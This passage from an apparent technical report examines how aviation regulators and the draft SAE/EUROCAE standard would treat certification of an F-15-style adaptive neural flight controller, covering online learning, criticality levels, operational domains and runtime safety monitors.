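SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. In its annual report, EUROCAE (2026) describes it as the first international standard of its kind. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting, gives June 2026 as the target for publication, although the first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more comments from August 2025. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. Even after publication, an industry standard counts towards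 certification only once an authority accepts it.

### Frozen models and models that keep learning

The FAA distinguishes "learned AI", which stays the same in operation, from "learning AI", which keeps changing. A developer can assure the safety of a learned model once, during design. If flight data show a weakness, the developer can retrain the model on the ground, but each new version goes through safety assurance before it enters service.

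That approach doesn't work for online learning. The second F-15 design can change its weights 80 times a second, and every change produces an untested version. The FAA therefore concludes that assurance would have to cover the learning process. It warns that a learning system could learn inaccurate information or become less safe than it was when it entered service, and suggests that new regulations might require active monitoring or repeated certification.

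The agency has made work on online learning a lower priority. In 2024 it expected methods for frozen models in highly critical systems to be possible within three to five years, but methods for online learning would probably stay at the discovery stage for more than three. Discovery is only the first stage, so even if that forecast was right, it doesn't imply that methods for online learning will be ready in 2027.

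SAE International and EUROCAE exclude online learning from the first issue of their standard. It covers only supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known answers, and the training must take place before use. According to the slides, a deployed model is software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. A DCS doesn't fit either category, because its code can be correct while the corrections it has learned are wrong.

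Learning assurance, the central idea in EASA's concept paper, poses a similar difficulty for controllers that learn in flight. It requires developers to show that they have identified and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the resulting model works well enough on new data. They can do this when training ends before approval. But when a network adapts to a broken aileron within seconds, the controller uses the result before anyone can check it.

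The third issue of the concept paper adds reinforcement learning, and EUROCAE plans an analysis of it for mid-2027. Developers can train a policy by trial and error in a simulator and freeze it before flight, as they could with the parachute software of Lazarus and colleagues. Guidance on reinforcement learning could therefore appear without covering controllers that learn in flight.

A developer might argue that a simple adaptive controller doesn't count as a learning system. The Sigma-Pi network flown on the F-15 is a weighted sum with a fixed update rule, and its weights resemble the accumulated error that many conventional controllers store and update. On this view, the software never changes, so the existing rules are enough.

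The FAA distinguishes algorithms that stay under the designer's direct control from those that adapt in operation. The network's weights alter the controller's effective gains, so the second description fits better. Persuading the FAA otherwise would help the developer little, because gain and phase margins assume fixed gains and the developer would still need other evidence that the aircraft stays stable.

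### How critical a learned function may be

Aviation software is assigned a level based on the harm its failure could cause. Level A covers failures that could be catastrophic, B hazardous ones, C major ones, D minor ones, and E those with no effect on safety. The more severe the possible failure, the more evidence the developer must produce.

EASA will initially accept supervised learning only up to level C, and unsupervised learning, in which the training data carry no labels, only at level D. The agency explains that it has little operational experience and that developers don't yet have a way to meet some of the hardest objectives for the highest levels. The draft from SAE and EUROCAE also stops at level C for aircraft. The FAA sets no fixed ceiling in its roadmap but wants developers to start with functions whose failure would be minor.

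These limits are a serious obstacle for a flight controller. In NASA's simulations, a runaway network without a limiter took the F-15 to 11 g and put more than twice the design load on the forward fuselage. Software whose failure could break up a passenger aircraft belongs at level A.

One way around this is to limit the harm that the learned part can do. Existing guidelines for aircraft systems can allow one part to be developed to a lower level if an independent part, developed to level A, protects against the same failure. A conventional limiter could provide that protection. EASA doesn't allow developers to lower the level of items inside the component that contains the learned model, so the limiter would probably have to be outside that component.

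Limiting the network also weakens its correction, and a limit strict enough to make every failure of the network minor or major might stop it from saving a badly damaged aircraft. The limit also affects only the level of criticality, and the draft standard would exclude a DCS that learns in flight even at level D.

### Operating conditions and monitoring

EASA asks for two descriptions of the conditions in which a model works. The operational domain covers the whole system, and the operational design domain covers the component that contains the model. For the F-15, the operational domain could resemble the limits NASA set for its second design, such as Mach 0.55 to 0.95 and 15,000 to 35,000 feet. The operational design domain would include the range and combinations of values in each data frame.

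This suits the F-15's pre-trained network, which estimates derivatives for an intact aircraft, but it is harder to apply to the DCS. If the domain includes only the derivative errors of normal flight, the network would be operating outside it as soon as an aileron broke. If it also includes large errors, the developer needs data showing that the network can handle them, and data on severe damage are the scarcest.

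A novelty detector could check in flight whether the data are still within such a domain, much as DLR's monitor did for its drone's camera images. Data outside the domain are a good reason to stop relying on a frozen model's output, but the same alarm may mean that an adaptive controller has just become useful.

Both authorities also expect developers to monitor a model's performance after it enters service. The FAA would do this through its existing programme for fleet-wide safety problems. It expects developers to consider, before approval, the range of conditions a model will meet over its service life. If those conditions later change, the same programme would deal with the consequences. EASA wants systems to record data for continuous safety monitoring and accident investigations. These measures can reveal a problem that recurs over many flights, but they can't save an aircraft whose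 network learns a harmful correction during one flight.

That requires a runtime monitor. ASTM International, another standards body, has published a practice, F3269, for systems that have one. It describes a trusted monitor that watches a complex function developers can't fully verify, and a switch that hands control to a recovery function when the monitor detects a problem. The practice is voluntary, and using it doesn't by itself show that a particular monitor or recovery function is good enough.

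The FAA lists runtime assurance among its research topics and asks three questions about it. For an F-15-type controller with an SVDD monitor and a conventional fallback, the published evidence suggests these answers:

| The FAA's question | Answer for the F-15 system |
|---|---|
| Did the designers get the monitor's evaluation model right? | Unknown, since the SVDD test used one normal flight and two failures |
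| If the backup can guarantee safety, why isn't it the main system? | The adaptive controller is meant to handle damage that the conventional one can't |
| How confident can anyone be that the backup is safe? | Reasonably confident on an intact aircraft, much less so on a damaged one |

The second answer undermines the third, because a developer who could prove that the conventional controller was safe after any damage would have no reason to install the adaptive one.

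### The certification record

Jacklin reported in 2008 that no authority had certified a flight controller with online learning for civil use. No later certification is well known, and the FAA's 2024 account makes one unlikely because it describes learning systems as a subject of continuing research. A learning flight controller would probably need special conditions, which are normally public, although issue papers for individual projects normally aren't.

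Machine learning has come closer to approval in other roles. The FAA cites ACAS X, the newer standard for collision-avoidance systems, which replaced rules that engineers had designed around particular scenarios with risk models developed through machine learning. Those models don't learn during a flight. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said an AI-based traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026. Detecting other aircraft is a very different task from moving the control surfaces of a damaged one.

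None of the test cases the authorities have chosen resembles the DCS. EASA's examples for aircraft include guiding landings visually, suggesting radio frequencies and taxiing automatically. The FAA proposes to study three kinds of model: those that recognise features in images, those that perceive an aircraft's surroundings, and those that replace equations too slow to solve in real time. The last kind resembles the F-15's pre-trained network, which replaced a large look-up table.

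### An application for an F-15-type controller

Suppose a manufacturer applies to certify the first F-15 design on a small passenger jet. An SVDD monitor, fitted before delivery, examines the data ahead of the DCS. A conventional controller takes over if the research system exceeds fixed limits. The manufacturer would have to divide the system into parts because the documents treat the parts differently.

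| Part | How it learns | Position under the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained network | Supervised, frozen before flight | Within the methods of the draft standard, up to level C |
| DCS | Online | Excluded from the draft standard; a research topic for the FAA |
| SVDD monitor | Unsupervised, frozen before flight | Excluded from the draft standard; EASA would consider it at level D |
| Fixed limits and conventional controller | Doesn't learn | Existing software standards, up to level A |

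The monitor is in this position because SVDD learns without labelled answers, which fits EASA's description of unsupervised learning. This may be surprising, since the monitor is much simpler than the DCS and never changes in flight. The manufacturer could instead train a classifier on labelled examples of normal flight and simulated failures. That would bring the monitor closer to the draft standard, but would make it depend on which failures somebody had thought to simulate. EASA acknowledges that the boundaries between types of learning are not sharp, so the manufacturer would be wise to settle the classification with the agency first.

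Some demands would take a lot of work but would not be especially difficult to meet. The manufacturer could verify the code, measure how long each calculation takes, and record the network's inputs, outputs and weights. It could replace the single 40-second training flight with normal flights across the whole flight envelope, and measure false alarms on separate flights. Ordinary engineering methods would also cover the fixed limits.

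For four other demands, the manufacturer would have no accepted means of compliance.

For online learning, the manufacturer would have to show that the DCS learns a safe correction soon enough after damage. The FAA has no agreed method for this, and the first issue of the joint standard won't include one.

EASA names guarantees of performance on new data as one of the least mature areas for unsupervised learning. Calibrating the SVDD monitor on whole flights would provide the most defensible evidence, but that evidence would cover only false alarms.

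Suppose the network produces a dangerous correction once in 100,000 flight hours and the target is 10⁻⁹ per hour, the figure Jacklin mentions for systems without a backup. If the SVDD monitor were the only protection, it could miss no more than one dangerous correction in 10,000. To show this with 95 percent confidence, the monitor would have to catch about 30,000 dangerous corrections without missing any. A simulator could produce that many, but the manufacturer would then have to show that the simulated ones represent real damage.

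EASA expects users to receive understandable, relevant and timely information about how a system reaches its results. An SVDD score shows a pilot only that the data are unusual. The display could also show which of the seven numbers had moved furthest from its normal range, but most pilots couldn't tell from a change in a derivative error what had broken. The RADD study suggests that explicit rules would help more.

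According to Ryan, the first rulemaking proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them, which matches Levels 1 and 2 in EASA's concept paper. A Level 1 system assists a person, who makes the decisions. A Level 2 system can act by itself, but the person keeps full oversight and can override it at any time. A Level 3 system has full authority to decide and act, with remote monitoring or no human involvement.

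A detector that only warns the pilot fits Level 1. The adaptive controller is harder to classify because the pilot can switch it off, which suggests Level 2, but can't oversee corrections that change many times a second. If EASA decided that an off switch wasn't enough oversight, the controller would fall outside the first proposal even if its network were frozen.

### What a manufacturer could do first

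The manufacturer could leave the DCS out and certify the detector as an advisory system at level D. This would be the easiest application to defend in Europe, provided that a false alarm or a miss had only minor effects. If pilots were told to abandon a take-off or shut down an engine whenever the warning sounded, the effects of a false alarm could be much worse than minor, and level D would no longer apply. A display that only recommended gentle manoeuvres would be easier to justify. It would also provide a false-alarm rate from thousands of hours of real flight, which the F-15 work lacks.

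Engineers could also train several sets of corrections on simulated damage, freeze them before flight, and let software choose among them. This avoids online learning, but the choice would become a critical function, and the aircraft would have no suitable correction for damage outside the training cases. The method would extend gain scheduling by using estimated damage, as well as speed and altitude, to select the corrections.

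The manufacturer could first test online learning itself on a small drone or an experimental aircraft. The FAA encourages this for AI in general, and suggests that level D may be appropriate on small uncrewed aircraft even for systems whose failure could lead to loss of control. On a drone over empty land, engineers could break real control surfaces, run the DCS with and without the SVDD filter, and count how often each version kept the aircraft flying. They could repeat the same damage often enough to measure misses and delays, which NASA couldn't do with a pilot on board. The results would only partly apply to a passenger jet, because a small drone responds faster, has a different structure and has no pilot reacting to every change in how it handles.
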